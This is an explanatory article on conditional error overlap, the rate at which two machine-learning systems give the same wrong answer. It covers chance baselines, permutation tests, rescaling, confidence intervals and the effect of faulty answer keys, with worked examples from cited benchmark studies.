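# Conditional error overlap: what it means when two machine-learning systems give the same wrong answer

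## The question and the five possible outcomes

Conditional error overlap (overlap, for short) is the share of items on which two systems give the same wrong answer, among the items that both get wrong. An item is a single input that both systems answer, such as an exam question or a photograph to label. Researchers use overlap as evidence that two systems fail for a common reason, such as a shared component or shared training data. The name appears in Billa's *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), a study of language models that take speech as input, but other researchers use different names for the same quantity.

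Researchers usually compare two systems by accuracy, the share of items on which a system's answer matches the answer key (the reference answers used for scoring). Accuracy doesn't show which items a system got wrong. Two systems that each score 80% may have failed on the same fifth of the items or on completely different items. Even if they failed on the same items, they may have done so for unrelated reasons.

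Models with similar scores can give very different answers. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared many language models in pairs on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines. Models of comparable accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among the strongest models, those with accuracy above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. Every model received the same prompts and answered without random sampling, so Yang and Wang attribute the differences to the models rather than to noise.

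A disagreement rate isn't enough to determine why models fail. If two models give different answers, one may be right or both may be wrong, and if they give the same answer, it may be right or wrong. Telling these cases apart requires checking the answers item by item.

### Sorting the items

An answer key lets us sort every item into exactly one of five outcomes. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) uses this sorting for a system that classifies skin lesions. One part of the system retrieves similar images and takes their majority diagnosis, while another part, a model that handles both images and text, reasons to its own diagnosis. The same sorting works for any two systems, A and B. The table below applies it to two invented pairs, X and Y. Each pair answers 1,000 questions with four options, one correct and three wrong (called distractors).

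| Outcome | Do the two answers match? | Pair X | Pair Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Yes | 700 | 700 |
| Only A right | No | 100 | 100 |
| Only B right | No | 100 | 100 |
| Both wrong, same answer | Yes | 90 | 35 |
| Both wrong, different answers | No | 10 | 65 |
| All items | | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last two outcomes together make up the joint errors, the items that both systems get wrong whether or not their answers match. Overlap is the number of identical wrong answers divided by the number of joint errors:

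overlap = (both wrong, same answer) ÷ (both wrong, same answer + both wrong, different answers)

This gives 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 for pair X and 35 ÷ 100 = 0.35 for pair Y. Every system in the table has an accuracy of 80%, and the two pairs have the same number of joint errors. The pairs differ only in what the systems answered when both were wrong. The systems in pair X nearly always chose the same distractor, while those in pair Y matched about one time in three, which is roughly the rate expected from random guessing among three distractors.

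Overlap is the conditional probability P(same wrong answer | both wrong), where the vertical bar means "given". It is computed by taking only the items that both systems got wrong and finding the fraction on which they gave the same wrong answer. For pair X, the probability of an identical wrong answer is 0.09 across all 1,000 items, but 0.90 among the items both systems got wrong.

The calculation requires the answer key because someone who sees only the two systems' answers can tell whether they match, but not whether matching answers are right or wrong. Paul and colleagues make this point about safety checks that compare two components of a system and raise an alarm when they differ. Such a check can catch an error that only one component makes, but it misses cases where both make the same error.

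### Why overlap leaves out the correct answers

The analysis discards 900 of the 1,000 items, including the 700 that both systems get right, because correct answers coincide by virtue of being correct. If two students both write that Lyon is the capital of France, it is reasonable to suspect that they used the same textbook, whereas both writing Paris gives no sign of this.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) restricts its comparison to questions that both models get wrong, because two accurate models will agree on a large share of questions just by both being right, even if they have nothing else in common. Two unrelated systems with 95% accuracy would both be right on about 90% of items. In the example above, overall agreement is 79% for pair X and 73.5% for pair Y. The 700 shared correct answers make up most of both figures, so a difference of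 55 percentage points in error overlap shrinks to 5.5 points in overall agreement.

The case for dropping the 200 items that only one system gets right is weaker. They contain no shared wrong answers, but they show the two systems behaving differently. Tieman and Markou (2026) keep these items when they compare pairs of models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. Their main measure divides the number of identical wrong answers by the number of items on which at least one model is wrong, which would give 90 ÷ 300 = 0.30 for pair X and 35 ÷ 300 = 0.12 for pair Y. They want to know whether a second model would expose the first one's errors, and it would do so on the items that only the second model gets right.

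Tieman and Markou also show that their measure is the product of two simpler ones. The first is joint failure, the probability that both models are wrong given that at least one is. The second is error agreement, which is the same as overlap. Joint failure is 100 ÷ 300, or one third, for both invented pairs, so X and Y differ on the full measure only because their overlap differs.

Which denominator is better depends on the purpose. Tieman and Markou's choice is more sensible for deciding whether a second model is worth having as a check, since a pair that seldom fails together is useful even if its few joint errors are identical. Overlap has an advantage for studying why two systems fail, because rarer joint errors do not by themselves lower it. For groups of five models, Tieman and Markou themselves use a version that counts only the items every member gets wrong. They argue that this separates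 how a group failed from whether it failed, so that a group isn't rated as diverse merely because it is accurate.

Overlap does not measure how often joint errors occur. A pair with only ten joint errors in 1,000 items, nine of them identical, would also score 0.90. The figure is also unstable when there are few joint errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both models were wrong on 15 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10, an overlap of 0.67. One match more or fewer would have changed the overlap by about 0.07.

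### Failing on the same items and failing in the same way

Two systems can fail on the same items without giving the same wrong answers. To see whether they fail on the same items unusually often, we can compare their rate of joint errors with the rate expected if their errors were independent. Two events are independent when knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an example with error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, both systems are wrong on 0.5% of items. If every error of the better system is also an error of the worse one, both are wrong on 5%. Joint errors can therefore be ten times as common as under independence, with no change in either system's accuracy.

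In pairs X and Y, each system is wrong on 20% of the items. If the two systems' errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on 4% of the items, or 40. In each pair, both are wrong on 100 items, two and a half times as many.

Cohen's kappa is a common way to put such an excess on a fixed scale. It takes the agreement that two raters actually reach, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most agreement beyond chance that is possible:

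kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means chance-level agreement, 1 means complete agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied the formula to whether each answer was right or wrong, to compare people with image-recognition networks, and called the result error consistency. Here, two systems agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. In the invented example, they agree on 800 of the 1,000 items, or 0.80. Independent systems with 80% accuracy would both be right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement is 0.68. Error consistency is then (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

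That value is the same for pair X and pair Y. Error consistency reflects how strongly the systems' failures occur on the same items, and it does not measure which wrong answers they gave. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), another comparison of people and image-recognition systems, identifies this as a limitation and addresses it with a second statistic computed only on the joint errors.

Failing on the same question and giving the same wrong answer call for different explanations. Difficulty alone can make systems with little in common fail on the same question. It does not in itself explain why two systems would then choose the same wrong answer out of three. For that, something must make both systems more likely to choose that answer than the other wrong ones.

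*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for both measures. It used language models to label statements about migrants as expressing solidarity, opposition to it, a mixture or neither, and compared the labels with those of human annotators. For three pairs of models, it divided the number of statements both models got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The results ranged from 0.57 to 0.64. The overlap, which is the share of these joint errors where both models gave the same wrong label, was lower, between 0.45 and 0.49. The two measures also ranked the pairs differently. Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120B had the lowest rate of joint errors but not the lowest overlap.

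### What counts as a common cause

A common cause is a factor that acts on both systems and makes their errors coincide. Geirhos and colleagues refer to the version of this idea associated with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: when two things are correlated, some causal link connects them, possibly through a third thing, even if neither causes the other. If two systems pick the same distractor far more often than they would if they chose independently, such a link presumably exists.

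Flawed questions can also cause two systems to give the same wrong answer. Ding suggests that the matching errors of GPT-4.1 and the Claude models may come from biases from shared training data, shared misconceptions, or flawed questions. On one question, all four models chose option D while the answer key gave B. The models could have made the same mistake, or the key could be wrong.

Sometimes the shared wrong answer points to a reason. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four language models from different families gave the same wrong answer on 6 of 198 GPQA questions. On one, all four calculated an energy change and reported 1900 kilojoules per mole. The answer key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in another unit. On another, all four identified the right chemical product but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure. Arithmetic slips would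 have produced different answers, so a shared convention or habit explains the agreement much better than coincidence does. The models may all have learned to report energies per mole, or the question may not have made the required unit clear enough, and a high overlap is compatible with both explanations.

### Other names for the same quantity

Several research groups have arrived at this ratio separately, under different names. Kim and colleagues call it the agreement rate when both models are wrong. Kostikova and colleagues call it the same-wrong rate, Ding calls it the same-wrong-answer rate, and Tieman and Markou call it error agreement. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* uses the term "observed error-agreement rate". An index for detecting copied exams has the same formula.

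Some similar names refer to other quantities. The "error overlap" of Geirhos and colleagues is the share of all items on which two systems are both right or both wrong, so it is 0.80 for both pair X and pair Y. The "false agreement" of Gorbett and colleagues is the share of all false claims that two models both accept as true, so its denominator includes claims that one or both models correctly reject. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports "wrong agreement" between two models as a multiple of what independent errors would produce, which can exceed 1, whereas overlap cannot. The quickest way to tell these figures apart is by the denominator, which for overlap contains only the joint errors.

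## How much overlap chance alone produces

Whether an overlap is high depends on the chance level, which is the overlap we would expect if both systems chose their wrong answers independently. Calculating it requires an assumption about how each system chooses, known as a chance model. The same overlap can look like strong evidence of a common cause under one chance model and like no evidence under another.

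### When every wrong answer is equally likely

The simplest chance model is uniform: a system that gets an item wrong is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. If the answer space has k answers, k − 1 of them are wrong, and each has probability 1/(k − 1). Two independent systems both give one particular wrong answer with probability 1/(k − 1)². They could match on any of the k − 1 wrong answers, so the probability of a match is

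(k − 1) × 1/(k − 1)² = 1/(k − 1)

The chance level is 1/3 for four options and 1/9 for ten. With two options there is only one way to be wrong, so the chance level is 1 and we learn nothing from overlap.

The formula holds even if only one system chooses uniformly. If B does, it will match A's wrong answer with probability 1/(k − 1), whatever that answer is. The formula can fail only when neither system chooses uniformly. It is then too low if they favour the same wrong answers and too high if they favour different ones.

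Many tests mix questions with different numbers of options. Kim and colleagues used a Hugging Face leaderboard where questions have between three and ten options, and more than 80% have ten. They averaged 1/(k − 1) over all the questions and obtained a chance level of 0.127. The average should instead include only the questions that both systems got wrong, because only those count toward the overlap.

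The difference can be large. On a test with 800 ten-option questions and 200 four-option questions, the average of 1/(k − 1) over all 1,000 is 0.156. Suppose the four-option questions are harder, and two systems are both wrong on 120 of them but on only 80 of the ten-option questions. The average over these 200 joint errors is 0.244, which is the overlap that uniform guessing produces. Compared with the all-question average, that overlap would look like about one and a half times the chance level.

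The choice of average does not change Kim and colleagues' main finding. Their pairs of models had an average overlap of 0.423. Uniform guessing could produce an overlap that high only if more than half of the joint errors were on three-option questions, which is implausible because most of the test's questions have ten options.

### Wrong answers are seldom uniform

The more serious problem is the assumption that all wrong answers are equally attractive. For each of 369 hard questions from two professional finance exams, the benchmark paper *FinExam-10K* (2026) calculated the share of a panel of language models' wrong answers that went to the most popular distractor. The median share was 0.923, whereas it would have been 0.605 if the models had chosen uniformly among the distractors. On 148 of the questions, all the wrong answers were the same.

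Uniform choice gives 0.605, which is higher than an equal split among two or three distractors would give, because the most popular distractor tends to get more than an equal share when only a few models are wrong. Suppose three models choose at random among three distractors. All three agree with probability 1/9, exactly two agree with probability 2/3, and all differ with probability 2/9. The share of the most popular distractor then averages 0.63, compared with 0.33 under an equal split.

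Overlooking this can make random choices look like convergence. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning with proverbs, uses the same statistic but compares it with 0.33, and reports that wrong answers converge on one distractor. In Amharic, where the models' accuracy was close to guessing, the share was above 0.50. A handful of models choosing at random could produce that figure, so it is weak evidence of any similarity between the models.

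The uniform model seems about right on some tests. *Mind's Eye* (2026) has visual puzzles with three wrong options, one of which the researchers designated as the distractor of interest. They tested whether models that answered wrongly chose it more than a third of the time, and found no evidence of this across the whole set or on any single puzzle. The wrong answers were spread roughly evenly over the three options. Researchers therefore need to check how wrong answers are distributed on their own test before relying on 1/(k − 1).

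### Each system's overall preferences

Small language models often favour one answer letter whatever the question. *ADAGE* found that Gemma 3 270M, one of Google's smallest models, chose option D in 89.6% of cases. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) estimated that Meta's Llama-3.2-1B picks A with probability 0.90 when it guesses. The estimate comes from presenting each question four times, with the options rotated so that the correct answer falls on every letter equally often. Any overall preference for a letter must then come from the model's guesses.

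Two models with such a habit would have a very high overlap even if they guessed on every question. Suppose each picks A 90% of the time and divides the rest of its guesses equally between B, C and D. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, their overlap will be about 0.87, compared with 0.33 under the uniform model.

Larger models have milder preferences of the same kind. Ding ran GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 48 GPQA questions, with the options in their original order and then shuffled. Both models chose D only about 15% or 16% of the time, when an even spread would give 25%. They still chose D less often after shuffling, so the content of the original D options can't be the cause.

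The pooled model allows for habits like these. It uses the share of each system's wrong answers that fall on each possible answer, counted over the joint errors. If p_A(j) is the share of A's wrong answers that are answer j, and p_B(j) is the same share for B, then

chance level = sum over all answers j of p_A(j) × p_B(j)

*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) uses this chance level in a statistic called misclassification agreement. The pooled model corrects for matches that arise because both systems favour the same letter or label throughout the test, but not for those that arise because particular items make particular wrong answers more likely.

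### Testing overlap by shuffling the answers

A permutation test uses the pooled model to judge whether an overlap is larger than chance would explain. The researcher lists A's and B's wrong answers on the joint errors, keeps A's list in order, shuffles B's and counts the matches. Shuffling removes any item-by-item connection between the two systems' answers but doesn't change how often each system gives each wrong answer. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) uses this kind of shuffle to test whether people's and models' answers to one puzzle are independent of their answers to another.

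Over many shuffles, the average share of matches approaches the chance level of the pooled model. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that produce at least as many matches as the real lists. A small p-value means independent systems with the same overall preferences would rarely match this often.

A flat chance level of 1/3 is inappropriate because models choose some answer letters more often than others. Ding therefore used this test to compare GPT-4.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other Claude models on the same 46 GPQA questions.

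| GPT-4.1 compared with | Joint errors | Same wrong answer | Overlap | Chance level | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The overlap is well above the chance level in all three comparisons, although the overlap with Opus is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The counts are small, and Ding calls the comparison exploratory.

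Shuffling underestimates chance overlap when the correct letter varies from question to question. A shuffle sometimes moves B's answer C to a question where C is correct, and it can't match A's answer there because A was wrong. If both the correct letters and the wrong choices are spread evenly over four letters, shuffling gives a chance level of 0.25, although two systems that pick wrong options at random would match a third of the time. The pooled formula has the same flaw.

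This may be why the chance levels for Haiku and Opus are below 1/3. The result for Haiku holds even with a match probability of 1/3, because ten or more matches in 15 would still occur less than 1% of the time. The result for Opus was already uncertain and becomes weaker, because six or more matches in 12 would occur about 18% of the time at that probability. Shuffling only among questions with the same correct letter avoids the problem.

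### Preferences given the true class

In classification tasks, the likely mistakes depend on the item's correct label. Billa gives examples from AG News, a collection of news stories labelled World, Sport, Business or Sci/Tech. Systems chose Business for stories about technology companies when the answer key had Sci/Tech. Few systems would choose Sport for such a story.

In an invented example, two systems have joint errors on 100 stories in a task with these four labels. The correct label is Sci/Tech for 50 of the stories and World for the other 50. On the Sci/Tech stories, each system independently answers Business 90% of the time and World 10% of the time. On the World stories, each independently answers Sport 90% of the time and Business 10% of the time.

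In either group, the systems' wrong answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so that is the overlap we expect. The systems are linked only by the preferences they share, so once we know a story's true class, seeing A's wrong answer doesn't help us predict B's.

The uniform model gives a chance level of 0.33, and the pooled model is only a little better. Across all 100 stories, each system answers Business 50% of the time, Sport 45% and World 5%, so the pooled chance level is 0.50² + 0.45² + 0.05² = 0.455. A permutation test that shuffled all 100 answers together would also average 0.455. An overlap of 0.82 would be highly significant under this test because the answers do line up item by item, but the true classes fully explain that alignment.

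The class-level model repeats the pooled calculation within each true class, then averages the results, weighting each class by its number of joint errors. Here the average is 0.82, the same as the overlap. This model accounts for matches that arise because two classes are easy to confuse. Shuffling separately within the Sci/Tech stories and within the World stories does the same.

Matching errors that the class-level model accounts for may still have an interesting cause. Both systems confuse Sci/Tech with Business, perhaps because they learned from similarly labelled examples or because the boundary between the categories is vague. The model shows only that this shared preference is enough to produce the overlap, without any further connection on individual stories.

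### Preferences on each single item

Stories within a class also differ from one another. Suppose instead that 45 of the 50 Sci/Tech stories are about company deals, and every wrong answer on them is Business. The other five are about national space programmes, and every wrong answer on them is World. Likewise, 45 of the World stories are about the Olympics, where every wrong answer is Sport, and five are about trade talks, where every wrong answer is Business. Each system's preferences within each class are the same as before, so the class-level model still gives 0.82, but the overlap is now 1.

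An item-level model accounts for this by estimating a separate set of preferences for each item. One wrong answer from each system is not enough to estimate these preferences, so the researcher needs more data from other systems or from repeated runs of the same system.

Tieman and Markou use other systems. They had 38 language models answer each question five times. To find the chance level for a pair, they set that pair aside and collect the wrong answers that the remaining 36 models gave to each question. They then calculate the probability that two of these wrong answers, drawn at random, are the same:

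chance level on one question = sum over wrong answers a of n(a) × (n(a) − 1) ÷ [N × (N − 1)]

Here n(a) is the number of times the other models gave wrong answer a, and N is their total number of wrong answers. Suppose they gave 100 wrong answers to a question, with 70 on one distractor, 20 on another and 10 on the last. The chance level for that question is (70 × 69 + 20 × 19 + 10 × 9) ÷ (100 × 99), or about 0.54. Subtracting 1 in each product avoids matching an answer with itself. The counts exclude the two models being compared so that their own matches don't raise the chance level used to judge them.

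The last step is to average over questions. For overlap, Tieman and Markou weight each question by how often both models in the pair got it wrong, on the same principle as averaging 1/(k − 1) over the joint errors. Their main measure, which also counts items only one model gets wrong, uses an unweighted average. When they recalculated it with matching weights, the ranking of pairs stayed almost the same.

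On tests with fixed options, the wrong answers of two different models coincided up to 3.2 times as often as the uniform chance level, 1/(k − 1), would suggest. Even an overlap of twice that level could be below average on such a test.

The estimate is less reliable on questions that few of the other models get wrong. The method requires only two wrong answers from those models, and both could come from repeated runs of a single model. The chance level for that question would then reflect how often one model repeats its own mistake rather than how likely different models are to make the same one.

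### Putting overlap on a common scale

Chance levels vary between tests, so raw overlaps are hard to compare. A common remedy is to rescale the overlap in the same way that Cohen's kappa rescales agreement:

rescaled overlap = (overlap − chance level) ÷ (1 − chance level)

As with kappa, 0 means chance level and 1 means complete agreement. The table applies the formula to the original news example, where the overlap is 0.82. The last row assumes that other systems have the same preferences as these two.

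| Chance model | What it removes | Chance level | Rescaled overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Matches due to the small number of wrong answers | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Pooled | Also matches due to favourite letters or labels | 0.455 | 0.67 |
| Class-level | Also matches due to classes that are easy to confuse | 0.82 | 0 |
| Item-level | Also matches due to the pull of each item | 0.82 | 0 |

A rescaled overlap is meaningless unless the researcher states the chance model, because the same data give 0.73 or 0 depending on which one the researcher uses.

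Some researchers report overlap as a multiple of the chance level instead. This is misleading when tests differ in the number of possible answers. With k possible answers, the chance level is 1/(k − 1), and overlap can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed k − 1. The maximum ratio is therefore 3 on a test with four possible answers and 6 on a test with seven.

Billa reports overlaps between a speech model and a matching transcription pipeline of 0.96 on a four-class task and 0.68 on a seven-class task. The rescaled values, 0.94 and 0.62, describe these results better than multiples of the uniform chance level. Those multiples are 2.9 and 4.1, which makes the lower overlap look more impressive. When both systems were wrong on the four-class task, they nearly always gave the same wrong answer, and 2.9 is almost the highest ratio possible there.

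Rescaling magnifies small differences when the chance level is close to 1, because it divides by a very small number. This happened in Tieman and Markou's analysis of groups of five models on WorldSense, a reasoning benchmark on which five wrong answers usually coincide by chance. The divisor averaged only 0.11, so a difference of 0.01 in the raw rate became about 0.09 after rescaling. WorldSense consequently produced the largest differences of any benchmark in that analysis. It is safer to report the raw overlap and the chance level alongside the rescaled figure.

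### How much a model's own preferences explain

Repeated runs of one system are the other source of item-level preferences. A language model that answers the same question many times may settle on a wrong answer. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs to study how much of the agreement on that answer follows from the model's preferences on the question, without any further dependence between its answers.

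Their data consist of runs, each containing 32 or 50 answers by one model to one question. They kept the runs in which the most common answer was wrong and recorded the share of answers that agreed with it. They then simulated each run by drawing independent answers, using the model's accuracy and its distribution of wrong answers in its other runs on the same question. They again kept only the runs in which the most common answer was wrong.

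Coverage is the simulated agreement divided by the real agreement. A coverage of 1 means that fixed preferences on each question reproduce all of the real agreement. A lower value means that the answers agree more than those preferences predict.

In Ding's published runs of three sizes of GPT-4.1, coverage was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The uniform model did much worse, reproducing only 34% to 55% of the agreement across the two benchmarks. A single set of preferences for the whole benchmark also failed on AIME. For the full-size GPT-4.1, it produced about a quarter of the agreement that separate preferences for each question did. This makes sense, because a wrong number that is likely on one problem isn't especially likely on the next.

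Zhang and colleagues then collected new runs from five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Coverage was between 1.00 and 1.06 for every model on both benchmarks. The small excess over 1 comes from estimating preferences from only three other runs, which makes the preferences look more concentrated than they are. Simulations with known preferences reproduced this excess.

Accuracy alone doesn't explain the contrast with GPT-4.1. The largest open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, answered 22% of its AIME samples correctly, which is within GPT-4.1's range. Its coverage was 1.04. But Zhang and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of model family from the effect of how the runs were collected. The GPT-4.1 runs came from 53 people on a graduate course who each wrote their own prompts, while all the open-weight runs used one fixed procedure.

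The prompts are a plausible explanation. If different wordings lead GPT-4.1 to different wrong answers, preferences estimated from one person's run will not predict another's run well. Zhang and colleagues found that a model allowing preferences to vary between runs more than accounts for the missing agreement on AIME. It is too early to conclude that GPT-4.1's answers depend on one another in a way that the open-weight models' answers do not.

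The study also does not identify where the preferences come from. With a coverage of 1, the model could still have learned its preference from its training data, and two models trained on the same data could have learned the same one.

### Whether to remove the pull of the item

The dispute over chance models is partly about what should count as chance. The argument for an item-level baseline is that a flawed question can cause matches by itself if its wording leads every system that misses it to the same wrong option. Under the uniform, pooled and class-level models, these matches can count as evidence of a connection between the systems. Under an item-level baseline, the chance level for that question is close to 1, so the matches provide almost no such evidence.

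Even a well-made question may lead different models to the same wrong option, because exam writers build distractors around plausible mistakes. *FinExam-10K* makes this point and therefore does not treat its concentrated wrong answers as proof that the models share an internal mechanism. Tieman and Markou likewise want a score of zero to mean that two models share wrong answers only as often as expected from the distractors.

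The objection to an item-level baseline is that a distractor may be popular because those who choose it share a misconception. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) examined students' answers to a physics test on force and motion. On seven low-scoring questions, an average of 89% of the wrong answers in one group of students, and 88% in a second group, matched a documented misconception about motion. If we used the other students' answers as the baseline, we would dismiss nearly all of these shared wrong answers as chance, even though many of the students probably made the same mistake for the same reason.

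Other evidence suggests that how tempting a wrong answer is depends on who is answering the question. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared the wrong options that language models and students chose on 502 reading questions. The correlation was only 0.315, where 1 would mean that both groups ranked the wrong options identically. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the wrong answer in 97% of its attempts at a physics question that 87% of students answered correctly. A flaw in the question that would mislead any reader can't easily explain this result.

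A baseline estimated from other language models therefore removes both the effect of flawed questions and the effect of any misconception common to language models. Because the chance level comes from matches among the other models in the collection, the typical pair scores about zero on rescaled overlap, however many mistakes the whole collection shares.

This makes the item-level baseline good for finding pairs that are unusually alike, such as two products built on the same underlying model, but it can't show whether language models in general tend to make the same mistakes. Overlap measured against the uniform or pooled baseline does reflect that tendency, but it also reflects the effects of badly written questions. Where students have taken the same test, their wrong answers could provide a different baseline. It would remove overlap caused by questions that mislead both people and models,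 while keeping overlap caused by misconceptions that only the models share.

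## How accuracy and faulty answer keys change the figure

The chance level is the overlap expected by chance on a given set of joint errors. The items in that set depend on how accurate the two systems are and on whether the answer key is right. A change in either can change the overlap a great deal, even if the systems choose among wrong answers exactly as before.

### How many joint errors there are

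Suppose two systems answer 1,000 items and their errors are independent. If each is 60% accurate, both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the items, or 160. If each is 95% accurate, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or 2.5 items on average. A researcher would need 64,000 items to collect 160 joint errors from the more accurate pair.

Errors are seldom independent, but the two error rates, p_A and p_B, still limit how often both systems can be wrong:

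max(0, p_A + p_B − 1) ≤ share of items both get wrong ≤ min(p_A, p_B)

The number of items both systems get wrong reaches its upper limit when the less accurate system misses every item the more accurate one misses. The lower limit is above zero only when the two error rates add up to more than 100%. If A is wrong on 70% of the items and B on 60%, both must be wrong on at least 30%. On 1,000 items, two systems with 60% accuracy can both be wrong on anywhere from 0 to 400 items, and two with 95% accuracy on 0 to 50.

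Where a pair falls between these limits depends on ρ, the correlation between the two systems' errors. Gorbett and colleagues give the relation:

share of items both get wrong = p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A)) √(p_B(1 − p_B))

When both systems have the same error rate, ρ equals error consistency, which was 0.375 for the invented pairs X and Y. With that correlation, two systems with 60% accuracy have 250 joint errors instead of the 160 expected if their errors were independent, and two with 95% accuracy have about 20 instead of 2.5. Most joint errors of an accurate pair therefore occur only because something makes both systems fail on the same items. The cause may be a similarity between the systems, but hard items and mistakes in the answer key have the same effect.

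### Intervals for small samples

An overlap based on few joint errors is imprecise, and a confidence interval shows by how much. The Wilson interval is a common choice for proportions because it works reasonably well in small samples and never goes below 0 or above 1. If o is the overlap, n is the number of joint errors and z is 1.96, the 95% interval is

[o + z²/(2n) ± z √(o(1 − o)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

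Ding found 10 matches in 15 joint errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which gives an interval of 0.42 to 0.85. With 100 matches in 150, the overlap would be the same, but the interval would be narrower, from 0.59 to 0.74. Three matches in three joint errors give an overlap of 1 and an interval of 0.44 to 1. Researchers should report the number of joint errors with the overlap so that readers can work out the interval.

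The Wilson interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of items. It leaves out variation between runs of the same model, as Epstein (2026) notes in *AusClinBench*, a test of language models on Australian clinical rules. Two identical runs of one model disagreed on 8 of 284 results, or 2.8%. At that rate, two runs of a 1,000-item test would disagree on 28 items, many more than the 2.5 joint errors we expect from two independent systems with 95% accuracy. Very accurate models may vary less, but a rerun could still replace a good part of so few joint errors.

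Tieman and Markou pair each of one model's five runs with each of the other's five, which gives up to 25 comparisons per question. This averages out much of the variation between runs. But the number of questions stays the same, so 25 comparisons on one question should not count as 25 independent joint errors.

### Different pairs fail on different items

Overlap is measured only on the items that both systems get wrong, so two pairs of systems that take the same test can be measured on different items. Suppose a test has 900 ordinary items and 100 trap items, which each have one very tempting wrong answer. When two systems are both wrong, they give the same answer a third of the time on ordinary items and 95% of the time on traps. In a weak pair, both systems are wrong on a quarter of the ordinary items and 80% of the traps. In a strong pair, both are wrong on 0.25% of the ordinary items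 and 40% of the traps.

| | Weak pair | Strong pair |
|---|---|---|
| Joint errors on ordinary items | 225 | 2.25 |
| Identical wrong answers on ordinary items | 75 | 0.75 |
| Joint errors on trap items | 80 | 40 |
| Identical wrong answers on trap items | 76 | 38 |
| Overlap | 151 ÷ 305 = 0.50 | 38.75 ÷ 42.25 = 0.92 |

The two pairs have the same overlap on ordinary items and on traps, but the strong pair's overlap across all items is much higher because traps make up 95% of its joint errors, compared with 26% of the weak pair's. A similar shift could partly explain Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models overlap more, even if those models are no more alike.

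One question in Epstein's test concerns an adult vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people that had recently changed. All 28 models got it wrong, and 25 of them gave the earlier Australian rule. When Epstein supplied the text of the current rule, all 28 answered correctly. The question was one of only ten scored questions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, the most accurate model, failed to answer correctly. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the least accurate, failed on 66. A shared error on this question therefore affects the overlap figure far more when both models being compared are strong.

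An item-level baseline corrects for traps that attract other models equally. We can also calculate overlap separately for each kind of item and average the results, using the same weights for every pair. If we weight invented items by their share of the test, 0.1, and ordinary items by 0.9, both pairs score 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.39. But the strong pair's figure for ordinary items would be based on only about two joint errors, so its weighted overlap would be very imprecise.

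### When the answer key is wrong

When the answer key is wrong, two systems that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error. Suppose the key marks a distractor as correct on 20 of 1,000 four-option items. Two independent systems each choose the truly correct answer 95% of the time and otherwise pick a distractor at random.

On the 980 sound items, we expect 2.45 joint errors, of which 0.82 are identical. On a faulty item, a system counts as right only if it picks the particular distractor that the key names, which has a probability of 0.05 ÷ 3, or 1.7%. Both systems therefore count as wrong on about 19.3 of the 20 faulty items. They give the same answer on 18.1 of these, nearly always the correct one. The overlap is

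(0.82 + 18.06) ÷ (2.45 + 19.34) = 0.87

With a perfect answer key, the conditional error overlap would be 0.33. The faulty key is hard to notice from accuracy alone, because it lowers each system's score only from 95% to 93.1%.

The same 20 faulty items matter much less for weaker systems, which have many genuine joint errors to dilute them:

| True accuracy of each system | Joint errors, perfect key | Overlap, perfect key | Joint errors, 2% of key wrong | Overlap, 2% of key wrong |
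|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 160 | 0.33 | 172 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 40 | 0.33 | 57 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.33 | 28 | 0.68 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 0.33 | 22 | 0.87 |

A faulty answer key can make overlap rise with accuracy even if the systems are independent of one another. For accurate systems, items with wrong keys make up about half of the joint errors once they make up (1 − accuracy)² of the test. At 95% accuracy, that is 0.25% of the items.

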